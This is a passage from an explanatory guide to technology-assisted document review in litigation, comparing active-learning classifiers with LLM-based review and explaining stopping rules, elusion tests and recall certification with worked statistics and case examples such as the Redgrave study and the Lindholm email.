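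Because the batches grow, a sample a hundred times larger needs only about 48 more batches, or about 1,450 extra labels at 30 per batch. A team that keeps the sample the same size needs no extra labels. Cormack and Grossman used 2,000 labels when they tested S-CAL on the opioid-industry documents. With so few labels, most of the documents that the classifier marks as relevant go unread, so its false positives are released with the rest unless someone checks them.

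### How training fails

A bad seed set can stop the classifier from learning anything useful. In the 2014 experiments, Cormack and Grossman also tried starting CAL with 1,000 random documents. On TREC 203, only two of these were relevant, and the review needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000 to reach 75% recall. Reviewers would notice such a failure quickly, because almost nothing in each batch would be relevant. They could fix it by restarting with a better seed, either a description of the topic or a relevant document found by keyword search.

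A seed set that covers only part of the subject is more dangerous, because the gain curve rises normally and then flattens as it would if the review were complete. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets in which 1% of each type is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets. There is a 37% chance that none of those would be relevant, in which case the classifier might learn to rank all spreadsheets low.

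Reviewers can look for such gaps by sorting the relevant documents by file type, custodian, date and issue, then sampling any group where suspiciously few have turned up. They can then add a seed for each missing group. CAL may also reach a neglected group through shared words, as it did with the Heron email, but this doesn't always work. On a few TREC topics with very few relevant documents, people searching by hand found documents that the 2015 version of CAL missed.

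Documents with little text give the classifier almost nothing to score. An email that says "Yes, go ahead" may approve the disputed deal, but its words appear in thousands of innocent messages. Its score will stay close to the score from b alone, which is 0.05 in the Heron example. A spreadsheet of figures or a photograph has the same problem. A team can find these records by sorting the low-ranked documents by length. It can also score an email together with its attachments and the rest of its thread, include the names of the sender and recipients in the text, and have people review what remains.

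Character recognition software converts scanned pages into text. If it misreads "transaction" as "transact1on", a classifier that counts whole words treats the result as a different word. Signs of poor recognition include pages with no text, a high share of words that appear in no dictionary, and few scans among the relevant documents. Better recognition software may fix the text.

Another remedy is to count short runs of characters instead of words, as Cormack and Grossman did in 2014. "Transaction" contains eight overlapping runs of four characters, and the misreading leaves five of them intact. A year later, whole words worked slightly better on their email collection, so counting runs makes most sense for damaged text. People have to read any pages that remain illegible.

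Labels can also drift as reviewers learn the case. They may reject emails about Heron in the first week and accept similar ones in the third, after discovering what the name means. The drift shows up as near-identical documents with opposite labels, or as early rejections that the retrained classifier scores highly. The team should write down the new interpretation, relabel the affected documents and retrain. This is easy with CAL because it retrains anyway, while a team using one of the simple protocols has to reopen a finished stage.

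Classifiers can tolerate many labeling errors. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer called relevant met the final standard, yet CAL reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. But the simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same label, so the experiment did not test what happens when reviewers change their minds partway through.

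## Using a large language model as the reviewer

In LLM review, lawyers write a description of what counts as relevant instead of labelling examples. The description goes in a prompt, the instructions for a language model, and the model applies it to each document. Law firms already have much of the wording in the review protocols they give human reviewers. A protocol runs from a few pages to several dozen, describes the case and defines what is responsive.

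### From review protocol to labels

*Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompt included the protocol's definition of responsiveness, key names and terms, and description of the issues in the case. It left out the sections on legal privilege and personal data, which a human reviewer can easily ignore but which might have made the model's answers worse.

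The prompt required the model to quote any passages suggesting that the document was responsive, argue for and against that conclusion, and then give a score. A score of 1 meant not responsive, 2 borderline, 3 responsive and 4 very responsive, and two other codes covered errors and documents with too little information. The score came last because a language model generates text in order, so its earlier arguments can influence the score. Software sent the model the same prompt with one document at a time and stored each answer beside the document for lawyers to read.

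If the prompt lists Heron as the code name of a prepay deal, the model can connect the email that says only "The Heron schedule is ready" to the deal and score it 2 or 3. If the prompt omits the name, the model will probably score the email no higher than 1, because it reads each email separately. Under CAL, the classifier learned the term "heron" from the reviewers' labels, but in LLM review someone has to notice the name and add it to the prompt.

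Lawyers therefore test the prompt on documents they have labelled themselves, read the ones where the model disagreed, and revise the wording. Too much revision can produce a prompt that fits only the test documents. EDRM's *Case Study*, from an e-discovery industry body, describes a team that guarded against this with three test sets. The first was used to teach the system a concept, the second to check whether it had learned the concept or only memorised examples, and the third, a representative set, to see how it would perform in practice. The team had chosen the documents in the first two sets by hand, so those sets could expose faults in the prompt but could not be used to estimate recall.

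Once the prompt works well enough, the software runs it on every document. The lawyers decide which scores count as responsive and check samples of the results.

### What changes from predictive coding

LLM review needs no training set. A classifier usually needs new training for each lawsuit, because each has its own definition of responsiveness. Its training set also contains irrelevant documents that the producing party would not otherwise have to show anyone, and lawyers have argued over whether to disclose them.

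Reviewing documents with a language model can still require lengthy preparation. In Mondaq's *Generative AI For Privilege Review*, a lawyer describes using one to find privileged documents among roughly 500,000 in an antitrust case. The lawyer first had to establish whether each law firm, attorney and outside party in the documents was on the client's side. This took close to two weeks, about as long as an expert would have needed to train a classifier. The review still cost about 75% less than having contract lawyers read everything.

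The model also gives written reasons for its score, which a classifier does not. A reviewer can use them to find the important passage quickly. But the model may quote a passage that does not exist or rely on an invented fact. Searching the document for each quotation with software will expose invented quotations, but not misreadings of real ones. The reasons also may not describe what produced the score.

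A classifier gives almost every document a different score, so a team can move the cut-off a little at a time. A system with four ordinary scores has only three possible cut-offs. If a cut-off of 2 or above returns too many documents, and 3 or above returns too few, the team has to revise the prompt and run it again.

Answers can also vary between runs because language models commonly choose each word partly at random. A borderline document may score 2 in one run and 1 in the next. Some settings reduce this randomness but don't always remove it. A team can run the same sample twice and count the labels that change. Switching to another model can matter more. Using the same prompts, Omrani and colleagues estimated recall at 96% for GPT-4 and 89% for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo.

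The producing party pays for every document the model reads, and pays again if it revises the prompt after a full run. In 2024 Omrani and colleagues could not afford to run GPT-4 on their whole collection. A classifier, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run. Cormack and Grossman trained and ran their S-CAL classifier in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after converting the documents into vectors, which took less than an hour. However, human labour can cost less in LLM review than under CAL, because writing a prompt takes about the same amount of work however many documents are relevant.

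### Early comparisons with human reviewers

*Beyond the Bar* was the first study to test LLM review from a written protocol in a live lawsuit. The collection held 133,638 documents, excluding images and other files with no usable text. Contract lawyers had reviewed 118,534 of them. Senior lawyers on the case then judged a sample of 547 documents, and their decisions served as the reference judgement. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's sample counts.

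| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Share of documents returned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% | 72% | 61% |

GPT-4 reached 96% recall by returning nearly three-quarters of the collection, which left people a great deal to check. Its precision was higher than the 45% or so that returning everything would have given.

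The human recall figure depends heavily on 90 sampled documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted. The senior lawyers judged 38 of them responsive. Scaled up to the collection, those 38 represent about 23,000 of the 24,000 responsive documents that the contract lawyers apparently missed. The senior lawyers could see GPT-4's answers while they judged. If its arguments swayed them, the study overstated GPT-4's recall and understated the contract lawyers'.

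The test was harder on GPT-4 in one respect, because it worked from the first version of the protocol while the contract lawyers learned about the case as they went. Omrani and colleagues also caution that later quality checks may have caught the contract lawyers' mistakes. The researchers all worked for Relativity, which was developing the system as a commercial product, or for the consultancy Redgrave Data.

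*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, published in the University of Florida's technology law journal in 2026, evaluates Relativity's aiR for Review. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues worked with a client and an e-discovery vendor to select 1,600 documents from one of the client's past matters, and compared aiR's decisions with those of human reviewers. The published version gives a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7% on relevance, while an excerpt released before publication gave 89% and 85%.

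These figures measure agreement with the human reviewers, who may themselves have missed relevant documents. The results varied with the type of document and were more mixed on issue coding, in which a reviewer marks which of the case's topics a document concerns. Accuracy on issue coding often depended on the nuances of the topic, so a tool that can separate relevant from irrelevant documents may still sort them badly by topic.

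### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a more ambitious comparison. Robert Keeling and three co-authors used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Documents that merely mentioned opioids or sales did not count.

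The managed review, in which a hired team works under supervision, used Relativity's older active learning software to rank the documents. A team of 24 people read 34,409 documents in that order and the other 10,595 later. In the aiR review, a lawyer developed prompts and the software labelled every document. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of answers and found 73 responsive. The document counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

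| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Returned, out of the 1,000 sampled | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive among those returned | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 77.9–94.2% | 52.3–75.3% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes aiR as faster and more complete, and says that many legal teams would accept its lower precision when missing a document could have serious consequences. The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron praised the test for its difficulty but raised two problems with how people had checked the results.

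Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the managed review team's own quality check had put its recall at 100%. The team had used the standard method of sampling the documents it set aside, which did not reveal responsive documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Those mistakes also went back into the software as training labels.

The second concerns the expert. After his blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had flagged, this time with access to aiR's reasons. He changed 10 to responsive and moved 6 more to borderline. Keeling takes this as evidence that aiR can help an expert catch mistakes. Cameron replies that the reasons may have persuaded the expert without being correct, since no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether aiR's reasons could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted. He suggests running the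 experiment in both directions, with an independent expert deciding the correct answers. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether aiR's reasons improved the expert's judgement or only changed it.

### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. They argue that the headline figures compare two different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was responsive, which they call filtered review. With aiR, the software's selection was enough, which they call unfiltered review.

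The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert judged responsive, so any tool whose results passed through them could reach a recall of only about 66%. Cormack and Grossman used the lawyers' recorded decisions to calculate how each tool would have done with and without the lawyers' filtering.

| Recall | Filtered by contract lawyers | Unfiltered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active learning | 64% | 97.2% |
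| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |

On these figures, adding or removing the contract lawyers changed recall by about 30 points, far more than changing the software did. The 4.5-point gap in the filtered column is about three documents in the expert's sample.

The unfiltered column makes active learning look better than it should, because the software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Handing them all over would have given a precision of only about 9%, against 28.6% for aiR. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that courts would probably consider such a review disproportionate. They make a fairer comparison between aiR and S-CAL, which they trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels and tested in 20 trials. S-CAL roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's cut-offs, and any differences were within the sampling error.

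S-CAL also agreed with the expert more closely than did the contract lawyers who had supplied its labels, with an overlap of 36% against 32%. The overlap between aiR and the expert was only 28% at the setting that produced 88% recall, but 42% at a stricter setting, the highest of the four figures.

The reanalysis undermines the claim that aiR found more than active learning could, but it does less to undermine the claim about lawyers' time. At the managed team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take between 50 and 65 hours, compared with 18 for the aiR review. After that, S-CAL would cost almost nothing to run. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use of aiR a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that, so they could not compare total costs.

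Neither analysis reveals much about other lawsuits. Both cover one set of documents, one review team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation was widely reported, so a language model's training data may contain more about it than about an obscure contract dispute. The documents were also not a random sample of the 1.4 million in the collection. Keeling attributes the low precision of both methods partly to low richness (7.3%). Cormack and Grossman answer that the TAR entries in their 2011 study reached at least 67% precision on collections with richness of 1.5% or less.

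Both sides have a stake in the result. Relativity sells aiR, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study to customers by promising a 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling, a co-managing partner of Redgrave, advises clients on discovery. He has also worked with vendors to create or test uses of generative AI, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. Cimplifi ran the managed review. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant whose reviewers did not know they were in a study, but Cimplifi sells reviews that combine people with AI.

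Cormack and Grossman also have a stake, because S-CAL is their patented method. The Redgrave authors do not appear to have published a reply.

### Evidence from literature screening

Researchers who write systematic reviews face a similar task. They search databases for every study on a question, then apply written criteria to the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. Recall matters most here too, because missing a study can change the review's conclusion.

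Results in medicine give reason for caution. Researchers had GPT-5 and a trained screening tool rank abstracts for various Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. Some studies that the reviews had included did not rank highly, so people would still have had to read every abstract.

A newer model did well on a different subject. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generated by language models, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen titles and abstracts. An engineer who could not see the model's decisions judged 322 of the same records and agreed with it on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. The model had excluded 2 of the 53 records that the engineer included.

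That is a recall of 96%, but with only 53 records, the true rate of wrongful exclusion could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%. Agreement fell to 80.1% on decisions about whether to include a study after reading it in full. The review also kept its prompt fixed and archived the model's raw answers, so others can inspect them even if a later run would differ.

Abstracts are easier to review than company email because their authors write for strangers and state the subject openly, whereas an email may depend on a code name or an earlier conversation. A good result on abstracts makes a good result in a lawsuit more plausible, but it cannot replace a test on the lawsuit's own documents.

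### How far practice has moved

LLM review has gone from a prototype in 2024 to a commercial product that large companies use in court cases. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* reports that LinkedIn used aiR to decide which documents were responsive in an antitrust case against it, and that in June 2026 the court treated the tool as a form of TAR. However, the lawyer who described the privilege review in Mondaq says that many colleagues still hesitate to use any form of TAR for privilege.

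Lawyers also combine the methods. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) describes using a language model to suggest keywords or to find good seed documents for CAL. Models that accept images can also analyse photographs, screenshots and handwritten notes.

These examples don't show how common LLM review has become. Firms that write about a new tool, or end up in court over it, are unlikely to be typical, and vendors have reason to make adoption sound widespread. Measuring adoption would take a survey asking a representative sample of firms what share of their reviews used a language model, and whether the model made the final decisions or only suggested them.

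### Summaries and chronologies

The same software can summarise documents, draft a chronology or assemble an account of the case. In January 2026 Relativity made aiR for Case Strategy generally available. Above the Law's *Relativity's Case Strategy Tool Goes Live* (2026) presents it as a way to understand a case rather than just sort its documents. Cameron notes that lawyers already rely on such output in live cases without any test comparable to the Redgrave study.

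Recall and precision work for yes-or-no labels because a reviewer can check each label against the reference judgement. A chronology has no such reference. Suppose a model lists 40 events in the history of the Heron deal and cites a document for each. A lawyer can open all 40 documents and confirm the dates, but that check will not reveal an important meeting the model left out. It also will not show whether "Yes, go ahead" approved the deal or something else the two people had discussed by telephone. Two careful lawyers might choose different events, depending on what they were trying to prove.

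The closest evidence comes from tasks in which a model extracts specific facts. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, the engineer also checked details the model had taken from 124 studies. The engineer and the model agreed on 85.6% of the entries overall, but on only 79.1% of those recording the direction of an effect. Each of those entries had a limited set of possible answers, while a chronology requires the model to decide which events matter and how they are connected. Even at 79% agreement, a lawyer and a model would disagree on about eight of the 40 events.

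## Deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

Under CAL, each batch of documents tends to contain fewer relevant ones than the last but costs just as much to read. By the end of the hypothetical million-document review in the earlier gain curve, reviewers were reading 25 documents to find one relevant one. The team has to decide when the next relevant document is no longer worth the cost of finding it, without knowing how many are left. Teams that use LLM review face a similar choice because, although the model labels every document, they still have to choose a cut-off score and estimate how many relevant documents fall below it.

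### Stopping rules based on the review itself

The easiest rule is to stop after a fixed number of batches. The team knows in advance how many documents it will read, but that number doesn't depend on how many relevant documents the collection holds. In the invented review, reading 15,000 documents is enough for 85% recall. If the collection had held 30,000 relevant documents, reading 15,000 could not have found more than half of them.

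Other rules extend the review as it finds more relevant documents. One that Yang and colleagues tested stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. The 2,399 comes from the field's usual sample size. The rule would end the invented review after about 11,250 documents, at 74% recall.

A team can instead stop when recent batches contain too few relevant documents. If 4% of a batch is relevant and a reviewer reads one document a minute, each relevant document takes about 25 minutes to find. Lawyers can weigh that time against what is at stake in the case, which fits the legal requirement of proportionality. But the team can't tell from a low yield how many relevant documents remain. If the classifier has learned to rank all spreadsheets low, the batches will stop turning up relevant documents while the relevant spreadsheets are still unread.

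The yield also depends on who is reading. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, describe a project involving more than 300 million documents from a failed Irish insurer, whose administrators were suing its former auditors. In one test, four experienced barristers read similar batches at about the same pace. At the 39th batch, two marked 3% and 15% of the documents relevant, while a third marked 97%. He had gradually broadened his idea of relevance, and read another 13 batches before his yield fell to 10%. A rule based on falling yield would have stopped the review at very different points depending on whose labels it used.

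In Cormack and Grossman's knee method, the software draws a straight line from the start of the gain curve to the current point. The knee is the point on the curve furthest from that line. The software then divides the average yield before the knee by the average yield after it. Once reviewers have read 1,000 documents and found 150 relevant ones, the review stops when this ratio reaches 6.

Suppose the reviewers in the invented review continue to 32,000 documents and find 80 more relevant ones. The knee is then at 15,000 documents. The share of relevant documents was 57% before the knee and just under 6% after it, so the ratio is nearly 10 and the review stops. Recall is 95% by then, above the 70% target for which Cormack and Grossman designed the method. The review had reached that target after 10,000 documents.

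Yang and colleagues propose a rule that works with any recall target and treats the classifier's scores as probabilities that can be added up. If the scores of the documents already read sum to 9,000 and those of the unread documents sum to 1,000, estimated recall is 90%. In their tests, the rule came close to a range of targets and cut review costs substantially. However, if the classifier wrongly scores the spreadsheets near zero, the estimate will leave them out too.

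These rules require no labels beyond those that reviewers already produce. None of them can guarantee a level of recall, because that requires a random sample.

### Working through an elusion test

In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the null set. In the opening collection of 1,000,000 documents, the review found 8,000 relevant documents and set aside 988,000 documents. Suppose a lawyer reads 2,400 of those 988,000 and finds 5 relevant ones:

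- documents missed = 5 ÷ 2,400 × 988,000 ≈ 2,060
- recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 2,060) ≈ 80%

This estimate is close, since the review actually missed 2,000 documents. But another sample could easily have contained two or nine relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.07% to 0.49%, or between 670 and 4,800 missed documents. The interval for recall therefore runs from about 62% to 92%, so the lawyer cannot tell whether the review was mediocre or excellent.

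The interval is this wide because richness is low. If 10% of the collection had been relevant, a review with the same recall and precision would have missed 20,000 documents, and a sample of 2,400 would have contained about 55 of them. The interval for recall would then have run from about 75% to 84%. At 1% richness, the lawyer would have to read a sample of about 27,000 documents to find 55 missed ones.

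Ahmadia and his co-authors give a similar example in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy. In a collection of 500,000 documents with 2% richness, a sample of 1,500 discarded documents gives an estimated recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the richness as exact when it was also estimated from a sample.

Recall may be low even when the sample contains no relevant documents. If a random sample of 300 discarded documents contains none, the team can be 95% confident that elusion is at most 1%, by a rule of thumb called the rule of three. In this collection, elusion of 1% would mean 9,880 missed documents and a recall of 45%.

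Some teams estimate the total number of relevant documents before the review starts and stop when they have found a chosen share of that number. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this countdown method seriously flawed. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, and the team wants to find 80% of them. An opening sample of 2,400 should contain about 24 relevant documents. If it contains 31, the team will estimate a total of about 12,900 and aim to find 10,300, a target they could not reach even by reading the whole collection. If it contains 19, they will stop after finding about 6,300, at 63% recall.

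### Certifying a level of recall

Lewis and colleagues offer a stopping rule with a guarantee. Before the review, the team reads random documents from the whole collection until it has found a chosen number of relevant ones. It hides these labels from the classifier and the reviewers. The team then counts these relevant documents as the review reaches them, and stops the review when the count hits a number fixed in advance.

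Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. If the review had found exactly 80% of the relevant documents, each relevant document in the sample would have an 80% chance of having been found. The chance that the review had found all 14 out of 14 would be 0.8¹⁴, or 0.044, which is below 5%. Thirteen documents are too few, because 0.8¹³ is 0.055. With 30 documents the review may miss two, since the chance of finding 28 or more at 80% recall is 0.044.

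In general, for a sample of r relevant documents and a recall target t, the review must find the smallest number j for which

Σ C(r, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≤ 0.05, summed from k = j to k = r

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. Lewis and colleagues supply the first two columns of this table. The third divides the first by the richness, and the fourth is j ÷ (r + 1).

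| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Documents read to obtain the sample at 1% richness | Average recall when the review stops |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 63 | 56 | 6,300 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 15,800 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 45,700 | 83% |

At a document a minute, finding 14 relevant documents takes about 23 hours and finding 30 takes 50 hours. The smallest sample often leads to a longer review, because the review can't stop until it reaches the last of the 14, which the classifier may rank very low. On the invented gain curve, reaching 93% recall means reading about 27,500 documents, and reaching 90% means reading 20,000. Using 30 relevant documents instead of 14 therefore adds 1,600 documents to the sample and saves about 7,500 in the review. Much larger samples add more reading than they save. A sample with 158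 relevant documents requires more reading than the review itself.

An unlucky small sample can greatly increase the number of documents that must be reviewed. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news stories, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the worst sample with 14 relevant documents led to a review of 152,324 documents in total, almost the whole collection. On another, the largest review using a sample with 14 relevant documents was 14 times the size of the largest using a sample with 30. The smallest sample required the least reviewing for stories about Algeria, a rare topic on which the classifier soon found everything.

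The guarantee depends on correct labels in the sample. If all 14 sampled documents must be found, a single irrelevant one mislabelled as relevant could keep the team reading to the bottom of the ranking. The guarantee also covers only system recall, because the rule counts a document as found even if the reviewer wrongly rejects it.

The same arithmetic applies to LLM review. Ahmadia and his co-authors suggest testing a prompt on about 1,000 random documents before running it on everything, if richness is adequate. At 1% richness, that sample would contain about ten relevant documents. Even if the model found all ten, the team could be 95% confident only that recall was at least 74%.

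### Testing until the review passes

Many teams run an elusion test when new batches seem to contain few or no relevant records. If the review fails the test, they add the sample to the training data, read more records and test again. Lewis and colleagues explain that this biases the result, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a team accepts a review if a random sample of 300 discarded documents contains no relevant ones. In the worked example, an elusion of 0.6% would correspond to a recall of about 57%. A review that poor would pass a single test 16% of the time. If the team tests five times, and the extra reading between tests barely changes the discarded set, the chance of passing at least once rises to 59%. Reporting only the last test would make the review look much better than it was.

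The same bias affects a team that tracks recall on one sample and stops as soon as the estimate reaches its target. If the sample contains ten relevant documents and the target is 80%, the team stops when it finds the eighth. Actual recall then averages 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, because the team always stops just after a find has raised the estimate.

A team can avoid this bias by deciding in advance what result it will accept and how many times it may test. The certification rule fixes the required number of finds before the review begins. A team that wants to be able to retest after a failure can make each test harder to pass. If it allows five tests and an inadequate review has no more than a 1% chance of passing each one, the overall chance of a false pass is at most 5%. The team should also record failed tests, whether or not a court would make it disclose them.

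### A sound validation protocol

In a price-fixing case against American chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018) ordered a protocol that deals with several of these problems. The court appointed an expert, Maura Grossman, as special master to help settle disputes over the search.

Under the protocol, the producing party draws a random sample of 500 documents that the review marked responsive, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that nobody read because the software ranked them too low. The party mixes the samples, and a lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it before. A party that reviewed everything by hand must also pass this test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected group.

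Suppose that in the opening collection people read 20,000 documents, marked 12,000 responsive and rejected 8,000. The sample might produce these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked responsive | 12,000 | 500 | 333 | 7,992 |
| Read and rejected | 8,000 | 500 | 60 | 960 |
| Never read | 980,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 980 |

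Estimated recall is 7,992 out of 9,932, or 80%. An elusion test on the unread documents alone would have left out the 960 relevant documents that reviewers saw and rejected, raising the estimate to 89%. If the team had not sampled the responsive group and had assumed all 12,000 of its documents were relevant, it would have estimated recall at 86%.

Low richness is a problem for this protocol too. The two relevant documents in the last row are consistent with anything from about 120 to 3,500 in the whole group, and that uncertainty alone allows a recall between 64% and 88%. Gilbert's order therefore treats the estimate as only part of the evidence. The requesting party also receives the table of labels and copies of the non-privileged responsive documents that the review missed. The two sides then consider whether those documents are new and important or marginal and repetitive. If they can't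 agree on whether the review is substantially complete, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review her decision. The order assumes the collection is complete, so the estimate does not count documents that a cull removed.

Harbison and colleagues point out that the people reading the sample in an ordinary elusion test know that every relevant document they find will lower the reported recall. They may therefore apply a stricter standard than the reviewers did, perhaps without realising it. In the worked elusion test, a lawyer using the reviewers' broader standard might have accepted ten documents instead of five, which would have lowered the estimate from 80% to 66%. When the groups are mixed, a lawyer gains less by being stricter, because they will also reject more of the documents that the review returned.

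Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, build blind judgements into the review itself, using the same Irish litigation. They hold that a recall estimate is valid only if it rests on relevance judgements independent of the process under test, and that it is useful only for comparing methods. They therefore compare TAR's recall with the recall an exhaustive manual review would have achieved. If an independent referee's judgements put TAR's recall at 72% and a full manual review's at 75%, TAR would have found almost as many of the relevant documents, even though 72% might look poor on its own.

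The blind labels will sometimes conflict with the original ones, so the team needs to decide how to settle conflicts before it sees any results. Ahmadia and his co-authors recommend a second pass in which the reader sees the original labels, reconsiders the conflicts and logs every change. This catches slips, but it may lead the reader to defer to the software, which was Cameron's concern about the expert in the Redgrave study. It is safer to send the conflicts to another lawyer who sees neither label. The team can mix in some documents on which the labels agreed, so that the lawyer doesn't know which ones are in dispute. It can then report recall before and after these rulings.

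### The 75% to 80% recall target

Ahmadia and his co-authors write that the federal rules require a reasonable and proportionate search and do not set a recall percentage. They therefore call it a misconception that a review is complete when recall reaches 75% or 80%, as lawyers often assume. Under Gilbert's order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a somewhat lower estimate does not necessarily mean the review was inadequate, and a higher one does not prove it was adequate.

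The best argument for a figure in this range is that careful readers often disagree. If two equally careful readers have an overlap of 50%, each has only 67% recall when measured against the other. A review with 80% recall against an independent, blind expert may therefore be as good as a careful human review. The range in Gilbert's order applies only to estimates made by such an expert.

The argument is much weaker when a team measures recall against its own reviewers' standard. Disagreement then accounts for little of the shortfall, and 80% recall means the search missed about a fifth of the relevant documents. The CAL baseline averaged 95% recall in TREC's 2016 tests, where the labels and the scoring matched.

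Cost doesn't determine a single recall target either. On the invented gain curve, going from 80% to 90% recall means reading about 6,700 more documents to find 1,000 relevant ones, which takes roughly 110 hours. That would be a small expense in the Irish insurer's lawsuit, where the claim was about $1 billion, but it could be excessive in a dispute over one employee's dismissal.

A fixed target also gives the producing party a reason to stop once it reaches that target. Lewis and colleagues point out that a party that would prefer to hand over nothing, but must produce 80% of the responsive documents, is no happier if its vendor delivers 90%. The party may stop at 80% even when further reading would add little expense, and the missing 20% may include the few records that matter most.

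An agreement on "80% recall" is also ambiguous. It could mean a point estimate of 80%, which in the worked example came with an interval from 62% to 92%. It could also mean 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, in which case a review certified with 30 relevant documents would reach about 90% recall on average. The figure may or may not count relevant documents that a cull removed or that reviewers wrongly rejected. Unless the parties settle these points before the review begins, they can disagree about whether the same results met the target.

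## Searching for a few critical records in a very large collection

Recall counts every relevant document equally. In a collection with 10,000 relevant documents, finding one more raises recall by a hundredth of a percentage point, whether it is a routine schedule or the message in which an executive approved a fraud. If a review with 80% recall is as likely to miss a critical record as any other relevant document, it has a one in five chance of missing a lone critical record. If the case depends on having all of ten critical records, the chance of finding them all is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If any one of the ten would be enough, the review will almost certainly find at least one.

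### The Lindholm email

In August 2010 Oracle sued Google, claiming that the Android phone system infringed its patents and copyrights in Java, a programming platform. Six days earlier a Google engineer, Tim Lindholm, had emailed Andy Rubin, the head of Android. Google's founders had asked Lindholm to look into alternatives to Java. He wrote that the alternatives "all suck" and that "we need to negotiate a license for Java".

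Judge William Alsup (2011) recounts in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* that Oracle obtained the message because Google's scanning software missed eight drafts of it. Lindholm's computer automatically saved nine drafts during the four minutes he spent writing. None of the drafts had an addressee, and only the last draft and the sent version carried the heading "Attorney Work Product". Google withheld those two as privileged but handed the other eight drafts to Oracle.

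Oracle's lawyers read from a draft of the email at a hearing in 2011, and Google then demanded the drafts back. Alsup upheld a ruling that the email was not privileged, and an appeals court agreed in Moore (2012), *In Re Google Inc.* At the trial that year, Oracle's lawyer questioned Lindholm about the email, which eWeek called a critical piece of evidence. Computerwoche's *How Google was tripped up by a bad search* cites legal experts who thought the email might never have come to light without the stray drafts. Google won the case in the Supreme Court in 2021, but it had spent months trying to keep this one message out of evidence. Finding or missing that message would have made almost no difference to the recall of Google's search.

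### Whether missed documents contain anything new

A search can miss a document and still find the information in it. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, argues that this is the normal case because the same facts recur in many documents. He tested this on nearly 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics, the rarest of which appeared on about one page in 714,000. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to find every topic. In 95% of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages, or 18% of the total, were enough.

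Roitblat also estimates the chance that missed documents contain a new topic. Suppose a review finds 50,000 relevant documents at 80% recall and so misses 12,500. A topic that appears in 0.006% of relevant documents has a 5% chance of being absent from the 50,000 and a 53% chance of appearing in the 12,500. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6% chance that the topic appears only in the missed documents.

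That calculation is reassuring about topics but much less so about single records. Even the rarest of the 64 topics appeared on about 17 pages. If a review finds each relevant document with a probability of 80%, its chance of missing a fact altogether depends on how many documents record it:

| Relevant documents that record the fact | Chance that the review misses them all |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% |
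| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

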